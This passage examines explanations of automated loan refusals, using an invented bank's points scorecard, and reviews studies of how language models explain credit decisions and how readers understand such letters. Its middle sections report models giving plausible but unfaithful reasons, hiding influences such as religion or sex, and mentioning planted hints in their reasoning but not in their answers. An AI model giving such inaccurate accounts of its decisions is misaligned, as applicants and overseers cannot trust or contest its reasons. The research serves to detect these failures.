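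*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) uses credit scoring to argue that the law should require a justification, not just a description of the model. The argument relies on an older distinction between how people reach a conclusion and how they defend it. We don't expect a judge to describe the brain activity behind her ruling. But a Polish court that consults an expert can't justify its ruling merely by saying that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that uses a credit score should meet a similar standard.

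Górski finds support for this in the EU's Consumer Credit Directive. Article 18(8) requires an explanation of the logic, significance and effects of the automated processing. Article 18(3) requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information about a consumer's finances. Guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, also advise companies to say why they consider the data pertinent. A bank that followed this advice would tell the applicant why it uses her credit history.

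Górski presents this as the right way to read the law, but acknowledges that courts have often accepted less. An Amsterdam court, for example, required a company to disclose only the general weights of its factors, not how they affected one person.

Górski goes too far in dismissing formulas and weights as useless to consumers. The evidence includes studies in which lawyers struggled to interpret passages where software had marked the most influential parts. Five numbers and a total are much easier to follow, and a consumer can use them to spot a mistake such as the missing card limit. The bank should therefore keep the points table and add its justification.

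### What the bank could truthfully write

To justify using card balances and credit history, the bank would need figures from its own lending. The figures in the next table are invented, like the rest of the example.

| | Card balance | Length of credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who fell three months behind within a year | 16% with a balance over 75% of the limit; 4% with one under 30% | 12% with under 3 years; 6% with 15 years or more |
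| The same groups, comparing people with similar incomes | 15% and 4% | 10% and 7% |
| Bad loans per 1,000 with the factor | 50 | 50 |
| Bad loans per 1,000 without it, if the bank lends as much as before | 62 | 53 |
| Loans per 1,000 that would then go to people the bank now refuses | 100 | 60 |

Income explains little of the difference between high and low card balances, which shrinks only from 12 percentage points to 11, but it explains half of the difference between short and long histories, which falls from 6 points to 3. Taylor's suspicion would therefore be partly right at this bank. The remaining difference might also reflect wealth, such as savings or help from parents, which the bank doesn't record.

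The costs differ as well. Suppose a bad loan costs the bank €2,000 more than a good one. Without card balances, the bank would make 12 more bad loans per 1,000 and lose €24,000, or €24 per loan. Without credit history, it would make three more and lose €6 per loan. Using credit history saves that €6, but for every 1,000 loans the bank makes, it refuses 60 people it would otherwise have accepted and lends to 60 others instead. If nine of the 60 refused would have fallen behind, the other 51 miss out on loans they would have repaid.

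The bank can only estimate these effects, though it could improve its estimates by lending to a small random sample of the people it now refuses. But on the present figures it has a good case for using card balances and a much weaker one for giving a long credit history 60 more points than a short one. It might write:

> We count your card balance because, among our past borrowers, 16 percent of those who had used over three-quarters of their card limit fell three months behind within a year, compared with 4 percent of those who had used less than 30 percent. The difference is almost as large among people with similar incomes. We think a nearly full card leaves people little room for unexpected bills, but our figures do not prove that this is the cause. The factor can be unfair to people whose card company gives them a low limit. Our case for counting the length of your credit history is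 weaker. People with less than three years of it fell behind twice as often as people with fifteen or more, but half of that difference disappears when we compare people with similar incomes. We estimate that using this factor saves us €6 per loan, but it also leads us to refuse people who would have repaid, especially young people and people who have recently moved to this country. Our head of credit approved both factors and is responsible for them. She reviews the figures every March and will drop either factor if it no longer predicts missed payments among people with similar incomes. If you think we should not use one of them, you can write to her, and she will reply with her reasons.

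The applicant can now object to the rule as well as to the facts in her file. She might show that her card company gave her an unusually low limit, or argue that €6 per loan is too little to justify turning away so many people who would repay. If the bank doesn't want to admit this trade-off in writing, its head of credit should probably reconsider the factor before anyone softens the letter.

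## When a language model writes the explanation

To spare its staff from writing thousands of these letters by hand, the invented bank could use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The scorecard could still refuse the applicant, with the language model only writing the letter. Or the bank could drop the scorecard and have the language model both decide on her application and write the letter.

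The applicant probably couldn't tell which of these the bank had done, but the bank would need to check the letter differently in each case. If the decision came from the scorecard, the bank can compare each sentence with its record of the points. If the decision came from the language model, there is no such record, and the reasons in the letter are more text from the same model. The bank can test them only by changing facts in the application and seeing whether the decision changes.

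Fluent writing is not evidence that an explanation is accurate. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk models, warns that language models write fluently whether or not the data they received supports the text, and that this makes a baseless credit explanation more persuasive than a correct one. American lenders also have a legal reason to check that explanations are accurate. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reads the commentary on Regulation B as requiring *faithfulness*, meaning that the stated reasons must be the ones that actually produced the decision.

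### Putting a score into words

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens tested how well five language models describe another model's decisions. They trained a conventional model on 1,000 German loan applications from the 1970s and calculated SHAP shares for 100 of the applicants it refused. Each language model wrote an explanation for each of these applicants, using the applicant's facts, the averages for accepted applicants, and the three facts with the largest shares, including whether each had helped or hurt. The researchers did the same with data on employees, school students and law school applicants.

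The models copied at least 90 percent of figures correctly on every dataset. They were less reliable at stating whether a fact had counted for or against the outcome. On the loan data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got this right 98 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 93 percent, and Mistral Large 81 percent. The small models did worse, with Ministral 14B at 68 percent and GPT-4o mini at 60.5 percent.

Across all the datasets, 86 percent of these mistakes turned a fact in the person's favour into a reason for the refusal. The researchers call them "plausible falsehoods". For example, the loan model counted having no checking account or a credit history labelled "critical" in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini never described such facts correctly. The invented applicant could easily receive a letter with this kind of mistake. Her income of €30,000 gave her 5 points more than the average for people just above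 the cutoff, but it sounds low, so a language model might write that it counted against her.

Sometimes the models made up a reason because nothing they received seemed to justify the decision. For a third of the students, all three main facts pointed towards passing. Two of the models then wrote "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past" to students who had never failed a class.

Some groups received more of these errors than others. In the employee data, one to five years of work experience always helped, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. Twice as many women as men had that much experience, so its letters gave 37 percent of women and 70 percent of men the right direction for the most important fact. Using a more accurate model prevents this gap, and the researchers found none with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. Hiding a person's sex from the language model doesn't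 prevent it, because the years of experience trigger the error.

The accurate models had other faults. Claude told 38 percent of the rejected non-white law school applicants, but only 12 percent of the white ones, that factors such as race had played no part in the decision. Because the letters had a word limit, this reassurance left less room for other information. Claude gave non-white applicants about half as many additional facts about their cases when it was given their race as when it wasn't. A bank can avoid this by not giving the language model any information about race.

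A bank can also catch wrong figures and directions automatically, because it already has the right ones. Van den Bulck and colleagues had another language model list the claims in each letter, then compared the list with the SHAP shares. They checked 100 of these lists by hand and found 94 fully correct. But a letter can pass every such check and still lead the reader to do something useless.

### True reasons and useless advice

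Arunkumar found an example in the case of the family barred from public housing by both their assets and their home. Google's Gemma 4 12B received the rules and the application, and explained that the family's assets "exceed the permitted limit of $100,000". This is true, and the model cited the right regulation. But it didn't mention the home, so a family that acted on the explanation would be refused again.

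To detect this, Arunkumar uses a measure called *recourse validity*. An explanation passes if changing the facts it cites could reverse the refusal without changing what the person is asking for, since a student who wants one kind of grant doesn't get it by applying for another. The explanation must therefore cite at least one fact from every sufficient set, not counting facts about the request. A language model lists the facts the explanation gives as reasons, and an ordinary program then tries every combination of values for them under the rules.

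Under the bank's 12-month job rule, a letter that cites the applicant's card balance passes only if it also cites her eight months in the job.

Arunkumar scored 141,750 explanations from 20 models in this way. The explanations covered 420 refusals under the seven sets of rules. Half of the refusals had one sufficient set and half had several. The standard instruction was to write two to four sentences for an audit log. Smaller models explained all the refusals, and larger models explained only those with several sufficient sets.

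The study then tested whether an ordinary correctness check could identify the useful explanations. The check was whether an explanation names a true reason for the refusal. Given one useful explanation and one that is not, this check tells them apart 93 percent of the time for the smaller models when a refusal has a single cause. When a refusal has several causes, the figure is 49 percent, no better than chance, both for the smaller models and for all 20 models together. The one exception was the set of rules whose causes share a fact.

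A language model is useful as a judge of explanations only if it is asked the right question. Three models rated explanations of refusals with several causes, and gave 84 to 89 percent of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. These ratings hardly separated useful explanations from useless ones. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna distinguished them 97 percent of the time and Gemma 4 31B 92 percent, but Qwen 3.8 27B only 67 percent. An agency that relied on a judge would still need some cases with known answers to check whether the judge was good enough.

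The next table gives the share of explanations that passed. "Reasoning" means that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

| Sufficient sets | 11 smaller models | The same models, asked for every rule | Four open models with reasoning on | Five leading commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Two | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Three | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
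| Four or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

Stronger models and models that reason do much better but have not solved the problem. With four or more sets, six of the nine models in the last two columns fell below 80 percent. More reasoning effort raised Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 76 to 93 percent on these refusals, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 76 to 78. Benefit applicants with four separate problems are also the least able to keep reapplying.

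The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the instructions asking the model to name every rule that caused the refusal. With that sentence, Gemma 3 12B went from 23 to 84 percent, and every open model that had started below 90 percent improved. The explanations became longer, and most of the smaller models also cited more irrelevant facts. Asking a model to tell people exactly what they would need to change made almost no difference. In the three smaller models that Arunkumar tried, the best remedy was to supply the complete list of causes, already calculated by a program, which brought their average to 95 percent. A complete list is awkward for American lenders, because the CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. But a lender that follows that advice may leave out the reason that will cause the applicant's next application to be refused.

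Recourse validity is also a generous measure, because an explanation passes if *any* change to the cited facts would work, even if the explanation doesn't include that change. A letter telling the applicant to bring her card balance down to 60 percent would pass under the original scorecard, although she would then score only 210. Arunkumar therefore took the changes that three of the models proposed and ran them through the rules. Those changes reversed the refusal in only 17 to 21 percent of cases, although 25 to 34 percent of the explanations had passed. In a wider test with 13 models writing directly to the applicant, every model gave working advice less than four-fifths as often as its explanations passed.

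The numbers have other limits. A language model listed the facts each explanation cited, and only one person checked its work by hand, reaching the same verdict on 95 percent of a sample of 200 explanations. The rules are simplified, and those for food assistance cover only people living alone. Most of the open models ran in a compressed form, and the commercial ones ran mostly at low effort. Arunkumar also did not measure whether models tell applicants when no change can help them, which is often the most useful thing an applicant could hear.

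### When the language model makes the decision

If the language model itself refuses the loan, there are no points or rules to compare its letter with. The model can produce a convincing reason whether or not that reason affected the result, so the letter alone doesn't show why the loan was refused, even though the same model made the decision.

Researchers test faithfulness by changing one detail of a case and asking the model again. If the decision changes, the detail mattered, and they can then check whether the explanation mentions it. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), Luo, Nahian and colleagues distinguish an *incomplete* explanation, which omits something that affected the answer, from an *unsound* one, which cites something that didn't.

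In an example from earlier research, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. In 100 attempts, it preferred the woman 74 percent of the time, often citing her problem-solving skills. When the researchers swapped the applicants' sexes and changed nothing else, it preferred the 54-year-old woman 70 percent of the time, and one explanation cited her age and experience. None of the explanations gave sex as a reason, though each would have seemed sensible on its own.

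In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues applied this kind of test to lending. Seven language models acted as loan officers and decided on up to 2,500 invented applications. Another model suggested details that might affect the decisions and wrote two versions of each application, with and without the detail. The researchers reported a detail as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions by more than chance would explain and the deciding model cited it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision flipped.

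Claude Sonnet 4 refused one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In the refusal, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, but in the approval, it wrote that the applicant's good credit outweighed the same ratio. Across all applications, it approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, yet it cited religion in only 12 percent of the decisions that flipped between paired applications. Five of the seven models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 points without mentioning gender. Two of Google's Gemma models also favoured applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

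These effects are small, and the rewritten applications may have differed in more than the intended detail. The researchers discarded 42 percent of their planned details for reasons like this, and they warn that the direction of an effect may come from other features of the applications. On the other hand, they counted any dismissal of a detail as a mention. A model could therefore pass the test by writing that religion is irrelevant to the loan even when religion affected the decision, and that explanation is worse than one that doesn't mention religion.

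A lender also needs to know whether the reasons a model gives are the main ones. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, examined this at the bank BNY with a task similar to listing a lender's principal reasons. Eight models matched 100 invented clients with financial advisers and listed three facts about each client as the strongest influences on the choice. The researchers then replaced each of the client's 18 facts in turn, three times each, with a very different value and recorded how often the recommendation changed.

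In 58 percent of the responses, at least one fact the model hadn't named mattered more than the weakest of the three it named. On average, changing the strongest unnamed fact altered the recommendation 70 percent of the time, compared with 73, 58 and 48 percent for the first, second and third facts it named. Some of this may be luck, because the highest of fifteen scores, each based on three attempts, will often be too high. Across all clients, the facts that models named most often were generally the ones that mattered most. But a client wants to know about her own case, and the list for a single case often left out an important fact.

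Language models may also misstate the direction of a fact's effect when they describe their own decisions. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compared models' statements about how facts affected their classifications, including some on loan data, with SHAP values for the same classifications. It concluded that models without special training can't identify a fact's effect. SHAP is an imperfect measure, but in the study's examples, a model said that a fact pushed its answer up when the SHAP values showed a strong effect in the opposite direction.

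### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a bank that looks there for the true reasons may not find them. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 exam questions, each with a hint towards a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favoured it. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged its influence in 40 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the model. For hints that gave the user's view, the average was 54 percent.

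In a simple keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5 percent of the time, but the final answer mentioned it only 28.6 percent of the time. Young suggests that models suppress the information, though final answers are also shorter and leave out a lot. Either way, a bank that keeps only the letter loses its best chance of noticing an improper influence. The bank should still be cautious about the reasoning. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same answers gave results up to 13 percentage points apart, and a planted hint in an exam question is much more conspicuous than a foreign-sounding name on a loan application.

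Some evidence is more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations help people and programs predict what the models will do in similar cases. Only about 7 percent of explanations from leading models, and 15 percent from small ones, misled every predictor tested. One such misleading explanation concerned a car that would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve into the men.

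An explanation can thus predict most of a model's behaviour but fail in the very cases where an applicant would have grounds to complain. Even if explanations predict the model's behaviour well on average, a lender shouldn't infer from this that the model ignores sex or religion.

### Asking a model what would have changed its decision

The applicant might ask the language model that rejected her application what she would have needed to get the loan. Researchers can easily test its answer by changing the application to match and submitting the new version in a fresh conversation.

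Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested the counterfactuals that seven models gave when predicting people's incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each task had so few facts that the researchers could run every combination and find the smallest change that would have altered the prediction. When they simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that changed the prediction, but the change was usually much larger than necessary. Asked how a house could have passed $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest possible value for every feature in 46 percent of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models tended to give one that was too small to alter the prediction. On the income task, the share of answers that changed the prediction fell from 97 to 36 percent.

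In the loan applicant's case, this is like telling her either that she would be approved if she were rich, debt-free and twenty years older, or that she should reduce her card balance to 75 percent, which would leave her 10 points short. The first answer is true but useless, and she could lose months acting on the second.

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) included yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. The changes the models proposed produced the intended decision in 33 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the model. The results also depended on whether the model could still see the earlier conversation. On a task about people's incomes, one version of Llama agreed with its own counterfactual 67 percent of the time in a fresh conversation and 99 percent of the time when it could see its earlier answers.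 A bank that tests its model within the same conversation may therefore get a result that is much too favourable.

Newer models may do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues compared ten models of different sizes on film reviews and pairs of sentences. The share of counterfactuals that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear advantage for more capable models, but their test was harder because a counterfactual also had to be close to the smallest change that would work. When Kalyvas and colleagues first told a model to identify the main evidence for its answer, its counterfactuals looked more like human reasoning but worked less often. A bank that revises its instructions until the explanations sound right could therefore make them less faithful.

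### What a lender should do

A bank with a scorecard should calculate the explanation and use the language model only to word it. The program that adds up the applicant's points can also list her sufficient sets and the changes that would get her a loan, and the language model needs only those results. Before the letter goes out, another program can check the letter's figures against the record and run any advice through the scorecard. The invented bank could do all this with a template instead of a language model. A language model would be more useful for answering her questions afterwards, such as whether a pay rise would help, as long as the answers also come from the scorecard.

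If the language model makes the decision, the bank has to test the model before using it to refuse anyone. The bank can submit several copies of each application with different names, religions and writing styles, repeat each version several times, and see which details change the results. It should look for influences the explanations omit and for stated reasons that make no difference to the decision.

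Luo and colleagues propose a further safeguard for individual cases. After the model decides, a helper removes every fact the explanation didn't mention, and the model decides again without seeing its first answer, so the removed facts can't affect the new decision. On exam questions with planted hints, this raised the correlation between how much a fact mattered and how often the explanation cited it from 0.27 to 0.87 in one small model and from 0.34 to 0.92 in another. Telling the models to ignore the hints helped less.

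The method makes the decision fit the explanation, which isn't always what an applicant wants. If the model had relied on her clean payment record but the explanation didn't include it, the helper would delete the best fact in her favour. The method also depends on the helper removing the right things, and a formal writing style is harder to remove than a sentence about religion. The bank could avoid some of these problems more simply by giving the model only the facts it is allowed to use, in a fixed form.

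Lenders can also train a language model to both make the decision and explain it. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) describes one for mortgages that predicted nearly as well as strong conventional models. Professional underwriters and prospective borrowers preferred its explanations to an untrained model's because they found them clearer and trusted them more. But people could also have found the explanations in the nursing example clear and trustworthy, so their approval can't replace a test of what changes the decision. If an American lender can't find out which facts led its model to refuse an applicant, it can't be sure that the principal reasons in its letter are true. Such a lender would do better to let a scorecard decide and use the language model only to write the letter.

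## Testing whether the person has understood

A bank can check every figure in a letter against its records and still not know whether the applicant has understood it. Besold and Uckelman count her satisfaction as a requirement, so on their account the bank should ask her whether the letter was clear and answered her question. But her answer would show only how she feels about the letter. In several experiments, people felt well informed by explanations that contained almost nothing, or grew more confident as they got worse at noticing a bad decision.

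### An empty "because" at the photocopier

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the best-known experiment on empty reasons. A stranger approached each of 120 adults at a photocopier at the City University of New York and asked to use it first. The stranger had either 5 or 20 pages to copy and gave no reason, an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The researchers counted the favour as small if the stranger had fewer pages than the other person, and as large if the stranger had more.

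| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. Langer and her co-authors concluded that people often grant a small request out of habit if it is worded like a request with a reason, and start to think about the reason when the favour would inconvenience them.

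Each percentage comes from 15 to 25 people, too few to prove much. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) calculates that the 33-point gap between giving no reason and giving an empty one has a standard error of 14 points, so the true gap could be far smaller. The evidence that the effect depends on the size of the favour is weaker still. The post also criticises a business writer and a journalist who retold the result as if "because" worked on everybody.

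Folkes ran three more photocopier studies, with 82, 42 and 96 people, for *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). In the first, people agreed less often when the stranger said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. The other two did not reproduce the original result, although Folkes had changed some of the wording. Langer and her co-authors replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

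A loan refusal is more like the large favour in the photocopier experiment than the small one, because the applicant has a lot to lose by accepting a bad answer. The experiment therefore gives a bank little reason to think that a letter containing no real explanation would satisfy her. But it does show why researchers testing an explanation should compare it with an empty one as well as with none.

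### Empty explanations from software

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) made that comparison with a meal-planning app. They asked 30 people to plan a day's meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten people used the app without explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read how the app used the mother's age, weight and height to work out her calorie needs, and how certain it was of each recommendation.

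Eight of the ten people with empty explanations agreed that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, as did six of the ten with real explanations and two of the ten with none. The app was a mock-up with no working algorithm, so the eight people with empty explanations who felt they understood its calculations were mistaken. The two groups with explanations reported similar levels of trust. When the app recommended a salad at lunchtime, four people in each of these groups chose it, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

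These groups were tiny, everyone in them had a background in IT, and choosing the wrong lunch does little harm. Another experiment suggests the opposite. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with an AI's prediction to help them. Fewer people followed the prediction when it came with a plausible but bogus explanation than when it came with none. However, a bogus explanation differs from an empty one because it makes a definite claim that a listener can disagree with.

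People also misjudge their own understanding when nobody is trying to mislead them. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people who had rated their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices work. A bank could similarly ask a reader to rate her understanding of a refusal letter, explain the refusal in her own words, and then rate her understanding again. If the second rating is much lower, the first was not a reliable measure of her understanding.

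### More information and higher ratings

Ratings of fairness are no easier to interpret. In *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021) showed 58 people loan refusals by a model trained on public home-loan records. One group saw only the applicant's details. A second also saw the model's eleven factors in order of importance. A third saw all of this and three changes, any one of which would have reversed the refusal. The participants rated what they saw on a scale from 1 to 5.

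| Average rating | Details only | Details and ranking | Details, ranking and changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own understanding | 3.17 | 3.87 | 4.12 |
| Fairness of the procedure | 3.28 | 3.40 | 3.91 |
| Fairness of the information given | 2.79 | 3.33 | 3.92 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.92 | 3.39 | 3.83 |

Every rating rose as participants received more information. Yet the model used gender and marital status, which American law forbids lenders to hold against applicants. Most participants considered gender the least appropriate factor, and one called it "borderline illegal". The fuller explanations didn't make the procedure fairer, so the higher ratings can't be evidence that it was fair. Participants may have felt reassured that gender came last in the ranking, although marital status came sixth.

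This was a pilot study, and Schoeffer and colleagues urge great caution about its figures. The effect on procedural fairness weakened when they accounted for the participants' own gender. The average participant was 25, and only 31 percent had ever applied for a loan. In their main study, *There Is Not Enough Information* (2022), people who thought they had been fairly informed also tended to trust the system more. Participants wanted explanations to be consistent, to show whether each fact counts for or against the applicant, and to give advice they could act on.

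Schoeffer and Kuehl (2021), in *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?*, question the assumption that a good explanation makes people think better of a system. If the system is unfair, a good explanation ought to make them think worse of it. The invented bank could apply this standard by writing letters about two scorecards, its own and a copy that secretly deducts 20 points from women. If readers rated both scorecards equally fair, the letters would not have made the deduction clear, which is what readers most needed to know.

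### More information and fewer errors found

These ratings don't show whether people can tell a right decision from a wrong one. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested this for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders in Britain. They recruited 8,860 British adults online and asked each to imagine being five different credit card applicants. For each application, participants saw a profile they were to treat as true, then a letter with the decision and an explanation. They then accepted or challenged the decision and earned money for each correct answer.

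Two of the five decisions were correct. The other three were wrongful refusals:

- The lender's data showed a debt-collection account that the applicant didn't have.
- The model refused a person with an income of £180,000 solely because of one debt-collection account.
- The model ignored another applicant's income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of explanation. The "data list" gave six facts about the applicant, with their sources and the averages for past applicants, but did not show which facts the model had used. "Factors used" gave only the facts the model had used, with the importance and direction of each. The third kind included the information from both versions, but only for the facts the model had used. The fourth added the exact rule, such as rejecting anyone with a debt-collection account in the past 24 months. The last three columns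 of the table show the difference from the data list in percentage points.

| | Data list | Factors used | Combined | Combined, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the refusal based on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Average for all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
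| Picked the change most likely to help | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Knew what part the algorithm played | 46% | −5 | −1 | −12 |
| Felt they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who saw the rule were the most likely to feel they had enough information, but the worst at judging the decisions. Belton and colleagues suggest that a rule leads people to check whether the lender followed it, when they should ask whether the rule makes sense.

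The missing income has another possible explanation. The data list made the applicant's £280,000 income hard to overlook by putting it beside an average of £43,166. The other letters left income out because the model hadn't used it, although participants could still see it in the profile. This can't explain the harm done by the rule, because the last two versions differed only in whether they included it. Adding the rule cut the share who challenged the refusal based on one fact from 71 to 59 percent.

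Some of the people who accepted these refusals may also not have made a mistake. The researchers called a refusal wrong if it conflicted with their own prediction of whether the person would miss a payment. A participant could understand the rule perfectly and still think it sensible to refuse a rich man who had recently been pursued by a debt collector. Participants could objectively check only the refusal based on wrong data, and for that refusal the kind of explanation made little difference.

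The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) gives the exact wording of the questions. One was whether participants had enough information about how the lender made the decision. People who saw the rule did have more of that information, so it was reasonable for them to agree. The lender would be wrong to take their agreement as a sign that they could find its errors.

The fuller letters did help people identify which change was most likely to get a refused application accepted. About 85 percent of their readers chose correctly, compared with 67 percent of those given the data list. The same letter can therefore make people better at planning their next application but worse at challenging the last refusal, much as the earlier distinction between recourse and contesting would suggest.

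A lender can't establish whether applicants understand its letters by showing them to specialists. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) presented legal experts with several kinds of explanation for an automated credit decision. In nine questionnaires and six interviews, the experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. If people who work on AI and law struggle with an explanation, most applicants probably will too.

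All participants in these credit studies were judging somebody else's application. A real applicant knows her own finances and might notice a wrong card limit sooner than a stranger would. She may also be upset, in a hurry or ashamed, and nobody pays her for correct answers. Because it is hard to guess which of these differences matters more, lenders have good reason to test their letters on people who have recently applied for credit.

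### A test the bank could run

Michie's standard of "ultra-strong" machine learning concerns how well people perform, so it does not depend on ratings. He also set two lower standards. Machine learning is *weak* if a system's predictions improve as it receives more data, and *strong* if the system also states what it has learned in symbols. The invented bank can meet the requirement for symbols by printing its scorecard as a points table. To find out whether the scorecard is ultra-strong, the bank must see what readers can do with the letter.

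Michie's standard requires a comparison group. The bank could give some readers the letter and others only the applicant's record, the refusal, and a dozen other applications with their results. The FCA's data list served a similar purpose. Compared with that list, the fuller letters helped people choose what to change but did not help them judge the model's rules.

Both groups would then answer the same questions about the invented applicant:

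| Question | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which data did the bank use? | Choose from ten facts, including savings, rent and age | The five facts on the scorecard |
| What would the bank decide if her record were different? | A card balance of 70% and only one recent application | It would approve her, with 225 points |
| | A card balance of 45% and one missed payment | It would refuse her, with 180 points |
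| Is there a mistake? | The letter gives her balance as 85% of her limit, but her statement shows €900 owed on a limit of €2,000 | Yes. The true figure is 45%, which would give her 230 points |
| Which step would get her the loan? | Pay the card down to 60%, get a pay rise to €40,000, or make no credit applications for six months | Making no applications, for 225 points |

The question about a mistake comes closest to testing whether users can point out where a system's reasoning went wrong, a requirement Besold and Uckelman take from an earlier account of human-computer interaction. Some readers should get a letter without a mistake, because otherwise a person who distrusts every letter would score full marks. In the FCA's experiment, somebody who challenged all five decisions would have been right about three of them.

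The bank should also test whether readers question its rules. It could add to the applicant's profile that she made all four credit applications on one afternoon, to compare prices for the same loan. There is no single correct answer to whether the bank should count these as four applications, so it should record only whether readers raise the point.

The bank should not combine the results into one mark, because a letter that helps people choose a step but stops them noticing errors could get the same average as a letter that does the opposite. The bank should also look separately at groups that may find the letter harder. People aged 18 to 24 judged 77 percent of the FCA's decisions correctly, the lowest share of any age group, and they are also the most likely to have a short credit history.

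The test need not be expensive. With 100 readers for each letter, the difference between two letters has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the bank could be fairly sure of a 20-point difference but not of a 5-point one. The FCA planned for 2,215 people in each group to detect a 5-point difference. The bank could use language models to reject the worst drafts first, but it would still need human readers for the final choice.

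Readers should rate the letter before they answer the questions, since finding out how little they know would affect their ratings. The bank can then check whether the people who feel best informed also answer correctly. It should plant errors only in letters about invented cases. For actual applicants, it can more usefully count how many of those who follow its advice and reapply get the loan, and how many of the errors applicants report turn out to be real.

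### A letter that pleases and a letter that passes

The bank might send the applicant this letter:

> Thank you for choosing us. We know this news will be disappointing, and we want to be open with you about our decision. We used an advanced algorithm to assess your application because we want every customer to receive a fair and reliable decision. We used it to check several aspects of your finances, since these help us lend responsibly. Unfortunately, you did not meet our criteria this time. We apply the same criteria to everyone, so you can be confident that personal opinions played no part. Managing your credit carefully can improve your chances, and we would be delighted to hear from you again.

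Or it might send this one, with the points table:

> We have refused your loan because you scored 195 points and we lend at 220 or more. A computer added up points for five facts. Please check them against your own records:
>
> - You have had credit for two years: 20 points.
> - Your card balance is 85 percent of your limit: 15 points.
> - You have missed no payments in two years: 100 points.
> - Your income is €30,000 a year: 50 points.
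> - You made four credit applications in the past six months: 10 points.
>
> Your income comes from your form and the other facts come from the credit bureau. If any of them is wrong, send us proof and we will work out your score again. If they are all correct, you could reach at least 220 points by either bringing your card balance below half of your limit or making no credit applications for six months, as long as the rest of your record stays the same. The enclosed table shows what other changes would do. We did not count your savings, your rent or your reasons for applying for credit. If you think we should have, or that one of our rules is unfair to you, tell our review team, and a person will look at your case.

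The applicant could not use the first letter to name one fact the bank had counted or to predict the result of any change. The letter omits the figure of 85 percent, so if the bureau had the wrong card limit, she would have no chance of noticing. She might take the advice about managing her credit carefully, pay her card down to 60 percent of the limit, and be surprised when the bank refused her again. Many people would probably still prefer this letter. It is polite, contains nothing false, and includes a "because" and a "since". It also says that the bank treats everyone alike, which several participants in the loan pilot gave as their reason for approving of automated decisions.

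A reader of the second letter could copy out the five facts and the two steps, so correct answers about them would show only that she had read it. The changed applications are a better test. The letter doesn't mention the case of a 70 percent balance with one recent application, so to predict that the bank would approve it, she has to find 30 and 25 points in the table and substitute them for her own 15 and 10. She could also spot the planted error by comparing the letter with her card statement.

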